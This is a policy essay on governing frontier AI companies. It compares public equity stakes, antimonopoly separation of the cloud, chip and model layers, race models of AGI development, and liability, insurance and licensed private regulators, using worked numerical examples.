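A stake can give the public cash-flow rights, control rights or both. A non-voting 5 per cent stake gives it only cash-flow rights. Suppose a company's directors expect to bring in $20 billion if they release a model now, or $15 billion if they test it for three more months first. The public would receive $1 billion from the early release or $750 million from the later one. The directors would still make the choice, and the company would still earn more by releasing early.

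Even ordinary voting shares might not help. Anthropic's co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the general vote, so a government with 5 per cent of the company could not outvote them. At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints the directors.

With half of all the votes, the Sanders fund could block any proposal that needed a majority, and it would often win outright because some small shareholders never vote. The bill also gives the fund half of every class of stock. Read literally, this includes the special stock through which Anthropic's trust elects most of the board, so the trust and the commission would each hold half of it. The bill does not specify what would happen if they disagreed. The public would also gain partly at a charity's expense, because the bill would halve the OpenAI Foundation's stake from about 26 per cent to 13.

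### What a public stake does to the race

A public stake could also slow the race between developers if it changed what winning is worth. A laboratory game run by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which players choose between Safe development and faster Unsafe development, can be used to check this. The table covers a nine-round game in which the maximum risk of a setback is 60 per cent and the rival always chooses Safe. It compares always choosing Safe with choosing Unsafe once, which is enough to win the 100-unit prize.

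| Arrangement | Always Safe | One Unsafe choice |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 59 | 103 |
| The public takes 5% of every payoff | 56 | 98 |
| The public takes 50% of every payoff | 29.5 | 51.5 |
| The winner gives the loser 20 of the 100 units | 59 | 84 |
| The winner gives the loser 40 | 59 | 66 |
| The winner gives the loser 50 | 59 | 56 |

If the public takes the same fraction of every payoff, the expected payoff from Unsafe is still 1.75 times that from Safe, so a player who maximises expected value still chooses Unsafe. Sharing the prize with the loser changes that choice only if the loser receives about 47 units or more. A proportional public stake also leaves the pace unchanged in Gan's model, where the pace depends on the prize as a share of the labs' total value, not its size in dollars.

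The public funds would all pay citizens rather than the losing company. A levy can still narrow the gap between winning and losing if it takes little from ordinary profits and nearly everything from extreme ones. In the game, players who tie earn 50 units each, so a levy that applied only above 50 would not affect them. It would have to take about 94 per cent of the winner's 50 units above that threshold before the Safe choice earned more. The Windfall Clause is this kind of levy, though it would need a very steep rate. OpenAI's old cap on investors' returns, which it gave up in 2025, was even steeper.

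These thresholds depend on the game's assumption that one small breach wins everything at a 7 per cent risk. If cutting corners were more dangerous or less decisive, a smaller levy could be enough.

Sanders's bill would also slow the race by making it more expensive to raise money by selling shares. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, half of it already in the fund, and it sells $10 billion of new shares to pay for a data centre. It must also give the fund $10 billion of shares. If the data centre is worth only what it cost, the earlier private owners' holding falls from $50 billion to $45 billion. They break even only if the data centre is worth at least $20 billion. A company that pays for its data centres from profits or loans avoids this cost, so the bill would hurt young laboratories that depend on investors' money most.

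The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects in *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* that the bill taxes gross receipts and so takes money that the laboratories need to reinvest. But the receipts only determine which companies the bill covers, and the tax takes shares, not cash. The institute's worry about investment is still reasonable because of what happens when a company sells new shares.

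The fund's votes might have more effect than its money. An owner of half of every laboratory earns about the same whichever of them wins, so it has no reason to want any of them to hurry. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this would be low enmity. But the bill forbids the commission to vote in any way that coordinates the conduct of competing companies. This clause is meant to keep the fund from running a cartel. It would probably also prevent the commission from slowing all the laboratories together, although Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down.

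### Alaska, Norway and Intel

Supporters of public stakes usually point to Alaska and Norway. Alaska's fund holds about $78 billion, according to The Fulcrum's *Can a Sovereign Wealth Fund Secure America’s Future?*, and has paid residents a dividend for decades. The payments vary too much for a household to plan to live on them. According to the bill, they were $3,284 per person in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025.

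Norway's sovereign wealth fund, at about $2.2 trillion, is the largest in the world. It invests only abroad, spreads its money over thousands of companies, and may not hold more than 10 per cent of the voting shares in any listed company. Norwegian ministers therefore rarely regulate companies in which the fund holds shares. An American fund that owned half of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia would instead have all its holdings in one industry, regulated by the government that owned the fund.

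Another difference, DeHaven points out, is that Norway and Alaska invested income from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders's answer, repeated in the bill, is that AI is a public resource too, because companies trained it on humanity's books, art, journalism and code. That is a serious argument for a claim on the companies that train models, but a poor one for taking half of a company that makes chips or builds data centres, which the bill would also do. A court might also have to decide whether a tax payable only in new shares is a tax or a taking of private property.

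The American stake in Intel is the closest legal precedent. In August 2025 the government turned grants to the chipmaker into about 9.9 per cent of its stock, for $8.9 billion, and received no board seat. Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker report that the stake has grown to about five times what the government paid. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026), they support public ownership but complain that there was hardly any public debate about this deal or the more than two dozen that followed. The Intel deal shows that a public stake can make money, but it offers much less evidence about control, since the government took almost none.

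### When the regulator is also an owner

The main objection to all these plans is that a state which profits from AI companies will regulate them gently, or rescue them when they fail. Axios noted that a stake in OpenAI would give the government a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit a model's release. DeHaven lists more conflicts of interest, since the government also buys from these companies, taxes and investigates them, and can sue, prosecute or subsidise them.

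Public ownership would weaken penalties. If the fund owned half of a company, a fine of $10 million a day for defying a stop order under the FRONTIER Act would cost the private shareholders only $5 million a day, and the public would bear the rest.

Voters would have the same interest as officials. If each person received $1,000 a year and a halt to training cut AI shares by 20 per cent, a family of four would lose about $800 a year until shares recovered. Trump acknowledged this effect in June, saying that if people benefited from AI's success, "they're gonna like it better" (Axios, *Trump*, 2026). The intelligence curse applies here too, because a government that relies on AI income needs its citizens' taxes less.

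Defenders can reply that the government already shares in every company's profits. On $100 of profit, it takes $21 in federal corporate tax. A 5 per cent stake would entitle it to about $4 of the remaining $79, which hardly changes its interest. A 50 per cent stake would entitle it to $39.50, bringing its total share to about 60 per cent of the profit. The conflict of interest is therefore a weak objection to Altman's plan but a strong one to Sanders's.

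In November 2026 the US government intervened in Nvidia's choice of chief executive, although it owned no stake in the company. Jensen Huang had resigned from the post after allegations of affairs, including one with a woman American intelligence believed was working for China. The shares fell sharply and the board ruled out his return. On 20 November Trump argued publicly for Huang, then sent members of his administration to persuade the board over the weekend, according to The Business Times' *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO* (2026). The board reinstated Huang that Monday, saying it had received "input from senior levels" of the government.

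Nvidia's share price rose more than 30 per cent that day, adding roughly $1 trillion to its market value, according to Romm, Ember and Smith's New York Times report, *Jensen Huang's return shows the lengths Trump will go*. Trump said the administration had looked into the matter and found no threat to national security. Asked whether the stock market had influenced him, he answered "Probably so", but said that the long term mattered more. The next day the attorney general, Todd Blanche, dismissed calls to investigate Huang, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump’s Nvidia intervention raises questions about corporate impunity* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission had already begun looking into Nvidia's accounts.

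If a government rescued a company in which it had no shares, critics of public ownership can ask what it would do for one it half owned. A Sanders fund would have gained about $500 billion in that one day. But the case shows that ownership is not needed for a rescue. The stock market, economic growth and rivalry with China were reason enough. Trump also had a personal stake, since he owned Nvidia shares and gained up to $15 million from the rise, according to the Korea Times column *Chips too big to fail* (2026). The episode does not show how much a public stake would have added to these motives.

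Nvidia's exports provide somewhat better evidence. In August 2025 Trump eased restrictions on selling its H20 chips to China, and the company agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of the revenue. The Treasury earned money from sales that his administration had restricted earlier that year on security grounds. The payment may have resulted from the new policy rather than caused it. On 3 December Huang argued for looser export rules by telling the Senate Banking Committee that more sales abroad would produce more tax revenue to fund the military, according to The American Conservative's *Trump's Big Bet on Jensen Huang*. A company could make the same argument more forcefully to a government that also owned half of its shares.

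Presidents have interfered in companies before. Cohen recalls in *La intervención en Nvidia presagia un nuevo tipo de "socialismo trumpiano"* that Truman seized steel mills during the Korean War until the Supreme Court stopped him, and that Kennedy pressed steelmakers to reverse a price rise. Obama's administration forced out the head of General Motors in 2009 as a condition of public aid. Only Obama's administration gained its influence over a company by putting in money.

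### Trustees and voting rules

Defenders propose to keep the owner away from politicians. Sanders's bill contains most of the usual safeguards:

- The president may dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.
- No more than four of the seven may belong to one party.
- Commissioners may not hold AI shares, may not have worked for an AI company in the previous two years, and may not join one for five years afterwards.
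- The commission must publish its votes every quarter.
- The government may not use the fund's money to rescue a failing company.

The first safeguard may already be out of date. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Supreme Court gave the president sweeping new authority over independent agencies in 2026. If that ruling applies to the commission, a president could dismiss commissioners for how they voted. Congress's role in choosing commissioners is also a weaker check than it appears. The Senate majority leader draws up the lists for four seats and the Speaker of the House for three, so a party that controlled both chambers and the White House could fill the commission with people it trusted by counting some of them as independents.

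The ban on rescues would not have applied to the Nvidia case, because Trump spent no public money and instead used phone calls and the prestige of his office. Published votes would have helped more. If the fund had owned half of Nvidia, the public would at least have learned, though only afterward, whether its representatives had voted for Huang's return.

A smaller or more diversified holding would reduce the conflict at its source. Hill and Menke want the government to borrow $24 trillion over ten years and buy a fifth of the main stock indexes, so that it would not interfere in individual companies or depend on any one of them. They expect about $21 trillion to be left after the loans are repaid. Their estimate looks too high. Monthly purchases returning 10 per cent a year would reach about $40 trillion, not the $45 trillion they give, and interest at 4.5 per cent would cost over $5 trillion,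 which leaves about half of the $21 trillion they expect. An index fund would also still be exposed to AI. The S&P 500 rose about 4.7 per cent on the day Nvidia reinstated Huang, so a government with $24 trillion in the index would have gained more than $1 trillion from his return.

The last option is to give the shares to people rather than to a government fund. Fortune (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would use AI equity to fund Trump Accounts, the investment accounts that Congress created for children in 2025, while the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, prefers a wealth fund. Accounts in citizens' names would stop the government from voting the shares or spending the proceeds. But small shareholders seldom vote, so the companies' managers would face less opposition than they would from a commission. Families would still have a reason to want AI shares to rise.

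## Antitrust, structural separation and publicly run AI

Public stakes would give citizens some of the AI companies' profits but leave the companies as dominant as they are now. Antimonopoly policy tries to reduce that dominance. Two American law professors, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), set out the fullest programme of this kind for AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They want governments to treat parts of the industry as they once treated the railways, by limiting which businesses one company may combine and by making it serve competitors fairly. Sitaraman and Narechania (2023) had already warned in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that AI monopolies could harm users and threaten national security as well as distort markets.

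### The layers of the industry

A question typed into ChatGPT depends on four layers of technology. ChatGPT is an application that uses one of OpenAI's models. When Narechania and Sitaraman wrote, that model ran in Microsoft's cloud on chips designed by Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese company TSMC.

| Layer | What it supplies | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors that train and run models | Nvidia in design, with 80 to 95 per cent of the market by 2023 estimates, and TSMC in manufacturing |
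| Cloud | Data centres that other companies rent | Amazon, Microsoft and Google |
| Models | Trained systems, the data behind them and ways to reach them | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, with smaller companies such as Mistral |
| Applications | Products that people use | Many companies, including the leading developers |

The lowest layer, chipmaking, has the fewest companies. Only Samsung makes chips as small and powerful as TSMC's, and both companies need machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, which cost up to $200 million each. Competition among applications does little to reduce this concentration, because every application needs the layers beneath it.

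The model layer is harder to classify. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman calls it more competitive than chips or cloud, and says that the Chinese company DeepSeek matched or beat its American rivals with a fraction of their resources. But Narechania has argued that machine learning resembles a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. If he is right, a court could split a leading developer in two, and one company could dominate again a few years later. That is a reason to regulate the terms on which such a company deals with others.

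Narechania and Sitaraman also doubt that open-weight models will solve the problem. Most people who want to run such a model at scale still have to rent computing from the same three cloud providers, which can favour their own products or build on other people's free work. In 2019, for example, Amazon began selling a database service based on MongoDB, an open-source database. Google's Android is also open source, but Google and Apple still divide the market for phone operating systems between them.

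### Why antitrust cases are not enough

Narechania and Sitaraman support antitrust cases but expect them to take years in American courts, which have narrowed the relevant law since the 1980s. They prefer rules that apply in advance. They argue that legislators can write such rules for the chip and cloud industries because the structure of those industries changes slowly, even though models change every few months.

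The American case against Google's search business supports the view that antitrust enforcement is slow. The Justice Department sued in October 2020, and by the time the court ordered remedies in September 2025, chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. The judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but barred exclusive contracts for distributing its search engine and its Gemini app. The department had originally also wanted Google to sell its shares in AI companies such as Anthropic, but dropped that request in March 2025. Google and the government both appealed early in 2026.

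Partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers have mostly escaped antitrust action. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of three of them, Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received shares or part of the developers' revenue, along with some rights to be consulted or to limit dealings with others. The developers had to spend much of the invested money on their investor's cloud. The staff warned that such terms could make it costly to switch clouds and could give the investor sensitive information, but they did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

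Britain's Competition and Markets Authority looked at the same partnerships as possible mergers and found that it had no power to investigate them further. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had influenced OpenAI since 2019 but had never controlled it. Merger law depends on a change of control, and a cloud company can gain a good deal of influence without one. The European Commission's investigations of Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds under the Digital Markets Act avoid this difficulty because the test is how important a service is to other businesses, not who owns whom.

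### The tools

American law has long applied special rules to networks and utilities, where a few companies control something that everyone else needs. Narechania and Sitaraman would adapt several of these rules to AI.

- **Structural separation** forbids a company to own two linked businesses. Narechania and Sitaraman would separate the cloud from models and applications, so that cloud companies sell computing much as power companies sell electricity.
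- **Non-discrimination** lets a company own both businesses but makes it treat competitors as well as its own subsidiary. A regulator may also control the price.
- **Interoperability** makes products work together, so that a customer can move between suppliers and a newcomer can use what already exists.
- **A public option** is a service, such as a public cloud, that the state runs alongside private ones.

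They add cooperatives, in which the users own the business, and industrial policy that avoids strengthening the leading companies. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $52.7 billion for American semiconductor programmes. The government hoped it would produce at least two large clusters of factories, but did not commit to having two independent companies run them. If one company owned both clusters, chip production could continue after an earthquake at one of them, but that company would still control the supply from both.

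### A cloud company that owns part of a developer

Suppose a cloud company owns 20 per cent of a model developer, A, and also rents computing to A's competitor, B.

1. The cloud company expects to earn $1 billion by renting new chips to B.
2. If it makes B wait for the chips, B's next model comes out late, some of B's customers go to A, and A's value rises by $6 billion.
3. The cloud company's share of that rise is 20 per cent of $6 billion, or $1.2 billion.
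4. It gains $1.2 billion and gives up $1 billion, so it makes B wait.

With these numbers, the delay is profitable if the stake is above about 17 per cent. If A would rent the same chips at the same price, the delay costs nothing, so even a 1 per cent stake makes it profitable.

Structural separation would make the cloud company sell its shares in A and bar it from building a competing model, but it could still rent computing to both developers. Google would have to choose between its cloud and Gemini, or split them into two companies. Under a non-discrimination rule, the cloud company could keep its shares but would have to offer B the same chips at the same time and price. If B's chips were late, an official would have to find out whether there was a shortage or the company was favoring A. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer separation partly because it is easier to check what a company owns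 than how it behaves. Under an interoperability rule, the cloud company would still be tempted to favor A, but B could move its work to another cloud more easily.

Their precedent is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred railways from carrying goods in which they had an interest, so that they would serve all shippers equally. But in 1909 the Supreme Court held that a railway could still carry coal from a company whose shares it owned, provided the two were genuinely separate businesses. Later rulings narrowed this exception where the railway ran the coal company as if it were a department. A modern statute would also have to address partial ownership, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google each own only part of the developers they supply. It would have to set a limit on shareholdings and specify whether a right to a developer's revenue counts as an interest.

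Separation would also make it harder for AI developers to raise money. Cloud companies have been among their largest investors, and they can afford to pay more than other investors. If a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer must spend $3 billion of it on computing that costs the cloud company $1.5 billion to supply, the stake costs the cloud company only $2.5 billion. Without such deals, a young developer would have to raise the money from investors who get nothing back until it makes a profit. Selling stakes as large as Amazon's and Google's in Anthropic, or Microsoft's in OpenAI, would be difficult too.

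A US separation law would cover the three leading cloud providers, which are all American, but not Chinese companies such as Alibaba, which runs a cloud and builds models. Supporters of "national champions" say that America should therefore leave its largest companies alone. Sitaraman answers that competition keeps an industry inventive over the long run.

### Publicly run AI

A public option can mean a public model or a public cloud, which rents or lends computing to others. Sitaraman mainly wants a public cloud, so that governments do not depend on contracts with three suppliers.

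Switzerland has built the best-known public model, Apertus. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, with its parameters, code and the means to rebuild its training data. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words). Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so this version needed about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is about a sixteenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

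CalCompute is California's plan for a public computing cluster. SB 53 provides for a group of experts to design it and report by January 2027, but that part of the law takes effect only once the legislature funds it. New York is further along with Empire AI, a computing centre that its universities share. The largest plan is the European Commission's 2025 proposal to raise €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission expected private partners to supply most of the money.

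| Project | Size |
|---|---|
| Alps, the Swiss machine that trained Apertus | Just over 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips |
| Empire AI | About $400 million of public and private money at its launch in 2024 |
| European gigafactories, planned | €20 billion |
| One Google supercomputer in 2023, as Narechania and Sitaraman describe it | 26,000 advanced Nvidia chips |
| Anthropic's commitments when it listed in 2026 | $895 billion, nearly all for computing |

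Europe's whole plan costs roughly a fortieth of what this one developer has promised to spend over the coming years. Public projects on this scale can serve universities, let outsiders study a model whose development is fully documented, and give a government a fallback if a supplier cuts it off. They cannot hold down the price of frontier models, because they do not sell anything comparable.

### More competitors, faster race

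The strongest objection to the antimonopoly programme is that it would bring more companies into the AI race and so make development faster and less careful.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but slows the company down. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of doom.

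A simpler contest with invented numbers shows why this can happen. Suppose an industry spends half of its 100-unit budget on speed, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of that spending.

- **Two companies** each spend 25 on speed and 25 on safety. One that moves a unit from safety to speed has 26 of 51 units, so its chance of winning rises by 1 percentage point.
- **Five companies** each spend 10 on speed and 10 on safety. One that moves a unit has 11 of 51, and its chance rises by 1.6 points.

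The company with the smaller budget loses 10 per cent of its safety spending, compared with 4 per cent for the larger one. But a company's own safety matters only if it wins, and the smaller company has a 20 per cent chance of winning, compared with 50 per cent for the larger one. The expected loss of safety is therefore 2 per cent in both cases (10 per cent of 20 per cent, or 4 per cent of 50 per cent), while the gain from speed is larger in the crowded industry.

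Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that companies expect to gain from building the technology only while their number is below a critical level, and that above it they expect to lose but race anyway. Suppose winning is worth 100 if there is no catastrophe, every company loses 200 if there is one, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent whoever wins. The winner can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20, and a company that stays out can expect −80. Every company would prefer that nobody built the technology, but each would rather be the winner than a bystander. Dziuda explains in the account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that this is why firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

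More resources per company always bring the technology sooner. They lower the risk when there are few companies, because extra money can then pay for safety as well as speed, but raise it once the number of companies passes a critical point. Dziuda's conclusion, to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, is nearly the opposite of the antimonopoly programme. The same result also gives supporters of separation an argument. A law that cut developers off from cloud companies' money would slow them all down, and it would also lower the risk if the industry is already past the critical number.

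Other models give mixed results. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reached a different result from Polborn's 2026 model. In the earlier paper, players choose how far to push an unsafe activity that threatens everyone once it passes an unknown limit. The danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless, so going from five companies to two would not help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) treats Polborn's 2026 model as an older one-shot race with market structure added. In its own model, companies see at once when a rival stops, and the argument that all will stop by a certain point extends to any number of companies. If news of a stop travels too slowly, two companies are enough for an endless race.

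Gan finds that more labs raise the risk even when they don't share a fixed pool of computing power. In one of his checks, where each lab brings its own fixed amount of danger, competitive pressure peaks at three labs, so each lab may research more slowly as others join after that. This weakens the explanation that competition raises risk by making each lab research faster. Total risk still rises in all the cases he calculates, because there are more labs that could cause an accident.

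A larger public project could in principle slow such a race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a state-run entrant that puts safety first can improve the outcome in some circumstances, partly because private companies become more cautious when a competitor is cautious. The Harris School adds that Switzerland is "advancing a similar model". But a project can have that effect only if it might win, and the Swiss model, Apertus, could not. Gan is less sure how competitors respond. In a race among three similar labs, they respond to a small show of restraint by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would keep anyway, and by speeding up if it is worth less.

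### What dominance does to safety

The antimonopoly reply is that a company with no serious competitor also has little reason to be careful. Narechania and Sitaraman give the example of a cancer-detection program that controls its market because nobody else has the data. Its owner can raise the price and spend less on accuracy because hospitals have no alternative. The argument works well for faults that customers notice, but it is weaker for catastrophic risk, because a hospital that could change suppliers would not know which developer guards its model's parameters best. Merging the companies would not solve that problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers have little incentive to prevent harm that is widespread, delayed or hard to trace, and a monopolist would have no more incentive than other developers to pay for harm to strangers.

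Sitaraman's political argument is stronger. Powerful companies try to sway officials and may block regulation that the public wants. Competition can help legislators by letting them hear well-informed rivals contradict each other, as they could when Anthropic and OpenAI's president disagreed over such rules. If the two companies had merged to make the race safer, they would have sent one set of lobbyists. The 2026 model leaves out politics, so it includes the safety that consolidation might bring but not this political drawback.

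### Separation without more racers

Much of the conflict disappears once separation between layers is distinguished from breaking up a single layer.

| Measure | Number of companies racing to build frontier models |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies sell their shares in developers | Unchanged |
| Google splits its cloud from its model business | Unchanged |
| A court divides one developer into two | Rises |
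| Clouds must serve all developers on equal terms | May rise, since newcomers find computing more easily |
| Customers can switch between models easily | May rise, but winning is worth less |
| The state builds its own frontier model | Rises by one, which may be more cautious |
| Developers merge | Falls |

The separation that Narechania and Sitaraman care most about, between the cloud and everything above it, is in the safest part of this table. It takes power from the companies that own the computing infrastructure without adding a laboratory. It could still change how existing laboratories behave, because one that loses a wealthy parent company may spend more cautiously or become more desperate for sales.

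Easier switching could slow the race by making a head start less valuable, or speed it up by attracting more labs. In Gan's model, the race depends on how much an early lead decides who wins the market, and he suggests it might decide less because customers can switch. Under his formula, a lab racing against two others will accept a month's delay only if it makes the takeoff at least 8.3 percentage points safer. Suppose easy switching halves the value of a head start but also attracts a fourth lab. The prize falls from 50 to 43 per cent of the labs' total value, because the fourth lab brings value of its own, and the threshold becomes 4 × 0.25 + 3.75 × 3 × 0.43, or about 5.8 points. Four labs would then race more slowly than three do now. Even if the fourth lab raises the danger at any given pace by a third, the chance of catastrophe stays below 60 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for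 three labs now.

Nobody has measured how far an interoperability rule would weaken a head start, so the halving is an assumption. Interoperability could also make the developers' technology more alike. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are closely related. They also find the opposite problem, where companies wait to learn from a competitor's mistakes and too few enter the market.

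Equal access to the cloud also creates a safety problem. Narechania and Sitaraman note that the cloud is a useful place to stop dangerous users, for instance by requiring a licence from everyone who rents cloud computing. But a cloud company that must serve all developers equally cannot turn away a careless one unless the law makes an exception. If the company decides when the exception applies, it can again delay B's chips and call the delay a safety measure. If an official decides, developers will need that official's approval to get the computing they need.

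## Liability, insurance and licensed private regulators

Liability law makes a developer pay for the harm it causes but, unlike structural separation, doesn't restrict which businesses it may own. If damages match the harm, officials don't have to choose the developer's precautions, because the developer will take every one that costs less than the damages it avoids.

A precaution that costs c and lowers the chance of an accident from p to q saves the developer money on average when c < (p − q) × D, where D is the damages the developer would owe for the accident. If an extra month of testing costs $80 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 3 to 1 per cent, it saves an expected $200 million in damages (2 per cent of $10 billion), so the developer runs the tests. The American judge Learned Hand used much the same comparison in 1947 to decide whether the owner of an unattended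 barge had been careless.

Victims must also win in court. If only a third of them could prove that the developer's model caused their loss, the same month of testing would save about $67 million and the developer would skip it. Proof is hard when an AI model is one cause among several, or when nobody can say which precaution a careful developer would have taken. Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful, so victims no longer have to identify a missed precaution, but they must still prove that the model caused their loss.

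### When the damages exceed the company

A company cannot pay more than it has, and its shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, a name Steven Shavell gave it in 1986. The condition above must therefore use the smaller of D and the amount the owners can lose.

The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. If a safeguard lowered the chance that a model helps cause a pandemic of that size by 0.1 percentage points, it would be worth about $16 billion to the public, but much less to the developer.

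| Value of the developer | Value of the safeguard to its owners |
|---|---|
| $1.1 trillion (Anthropic at its listing price) | $1.1 billion |
| $50 billion | $50 million |
| $200 million | $200,000 |

Only the largest company has a financial reason to install the safeguard if it costs $500 million, and none does if it costs $5 billion, even though the public would gain more than three times that cost. Liability therefore works better on today's leading developers than it did when they were start-ups. It works worst on a small company that publishes a dangerous open-weight model.

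### Insurance, capital and near misses

One remedy is to require developers to buy liability insurance. Suppose a developer must buy $50 billion of cover, and a filter against dangerous requests would cut the yearly chance of a full claim from 0.4 to 0.1 per cent. An insurer that can check the filter would lower the premium from about $200 million to $50 million, leaving aside its own costs and profit, so a filter that costs $100 million pays for itself. An insurer that cannot tell whether the filter works charges the same premium with or without it. Shavell showed in 2005 that compulsory insurance can then weaken a company's incentive to take care, because its own assets are no longer at risk.

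Insurers also have no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, and their capital is limited. The world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had about $735 billion in capital in mid-2025, according to the broker Aon. That is less than a twentieth of the cost of the pandemic in the example. In the American nuclear industry, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits how much operators must pay. Each reactor's operator buys private insurance and must contribute to a shared pool after an accident, but the operators' combined liability is capped at about $16 billion. The law guarantees victims some money and spares the industry any costs above the cap.

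Minimum capital rules would make owners keep enough money in the company to pay for the harm it might do. They don't require an insurer to judge the filter, but they shut out anyone who cannot raise the capital. A $50 billion minimum would be a small burden for Anthropic but would bar almost every newcomer, so a rule meant to stop companies from risking other people's safety could also protect incumbents from competition.

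The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another repair in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would add punitive damages in smaller cases that revealed a risk of catastrophe, so that a developer paid for the disaster in advance, while it still could:

1. A developer's carelessness creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $16 trillion pandemic, an expected loss of $1.6 billion.
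2. The same carelessness has a 50 per cent chance of causing a small, provable injury, such as a failed attack that does $10 million of harm.
3. If the injury happens, the court awards $3.2 billion on top of the $10 million.
4. Before anyone knows the outcome, the developer expects to pay half of $3.2 billion, which equals the risk it created.

The plan depends on near misses, and a catastrophe may come without one. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that did not happen. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness. The award in this example is 320 times the actual harm, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that awards above nine times the harm would rarely be constitutional.

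In Gan's model, if courts could collect damages in full, each developer would account for all the danger it adds. This more than halves the chance of catastrophe, even though the prize for winning stays the same. Few real liability systems would come close to full collection, for the reasons above.

### Regulators that developers hire

Courts act after harm has occurred, and nobody could pay for the worst harms. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes private regulators that act beforehand. Gillian Hadfield is a law professor and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, though they first published the idea in 2019, before Anthropic existed.

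They see two faults in current approaches. Legislatures and agencies cannot turn general aims into technical requirements fast enough, and handing the job to industry standards bodies lets unelected people settle questions of value, such as what counts as discrimination. Their scheme divides the work:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants. These may be numbers, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or principles, such as public confidence in road safety.
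2. Private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. Every developer must hire a licensed regulator, which can write rules, monitor the developer's systems and collect fines. Developers may switch between regulators.
4. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

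In principle the regulators compete only on cost and convenience, because one that achieved less safety would lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark hope the fees will draw money and talent into better testing tools. A regulator could also work in several countries, and governments could recognise each other's licences, which would help with rivals beyond a single country's reach.

Their fullest example is a licence for companies that test frontier models by trying to get them to help with biological weapons. A group of experts would judge whether a company's methods justify "high confidence" that a model does not make such weapons easier for non-state actors to produce. The experts would decide what counted as high confidence and tighten the standard as the science improved.

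A government can count car accidents and soon notice a regulator whose clients crash 20 per cent more often, but a regulator that allows too much risk of a rare catastrophe is harder to detect. Suppose a lenient regulator allows a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe and a strict one allows 0.1 per cent. After five years there is a 97.5 per cent chance that no catastrophe has happened under the lenient regulator, so the two regulators' records will usually look identical. The licence then depends on experts' judgement of the regulator's methods, and a developer that wants leniency has a reason to influence those experts.

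In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Hadfield argues that governments should not simply test the models themselves, because adequate tests do not exist yet and a market would pay for their invention. She accepts voluntary checks for everyday dangers but wants compulsory checks for catastrophic ones, with the government setting the acceptable risk.

### Certification in exchange for protection

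*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a private body, authorised and overseen by government, checks that participating developers meet a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a developer's models could not bring tort claims against the developer. Claims under civil rights and consumer protection laws would remain.

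Ball proposes certifying whole companies instead of single models, because developers update models almost weekly and a threshold for "frontier" models soon goes out of date. The private body could also pass safety research between competitors, who risk breaking antitrust law if they share it directly. Several bodies would compete, since Ball doubts that anyone yet knows the best method.

Rewarding certification with protection from misuse liability puts extra pressure on the certifier to be lenient. Suppose a developer expects to pay $400 million a year over misuse, and a strict certifier demands $150 million of safety work while a lenient one demands $20 million. Either certificate would remove the full $400 million, so the developer would save $130 million by choosing the lenient certifier. Ball includes safeguards against certifiers competing to be lenient, but whoever enforces them must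 be able to recognise leniency before a disaster. Victims would lose their main way of challenging a bad certificate.

### What California enacted

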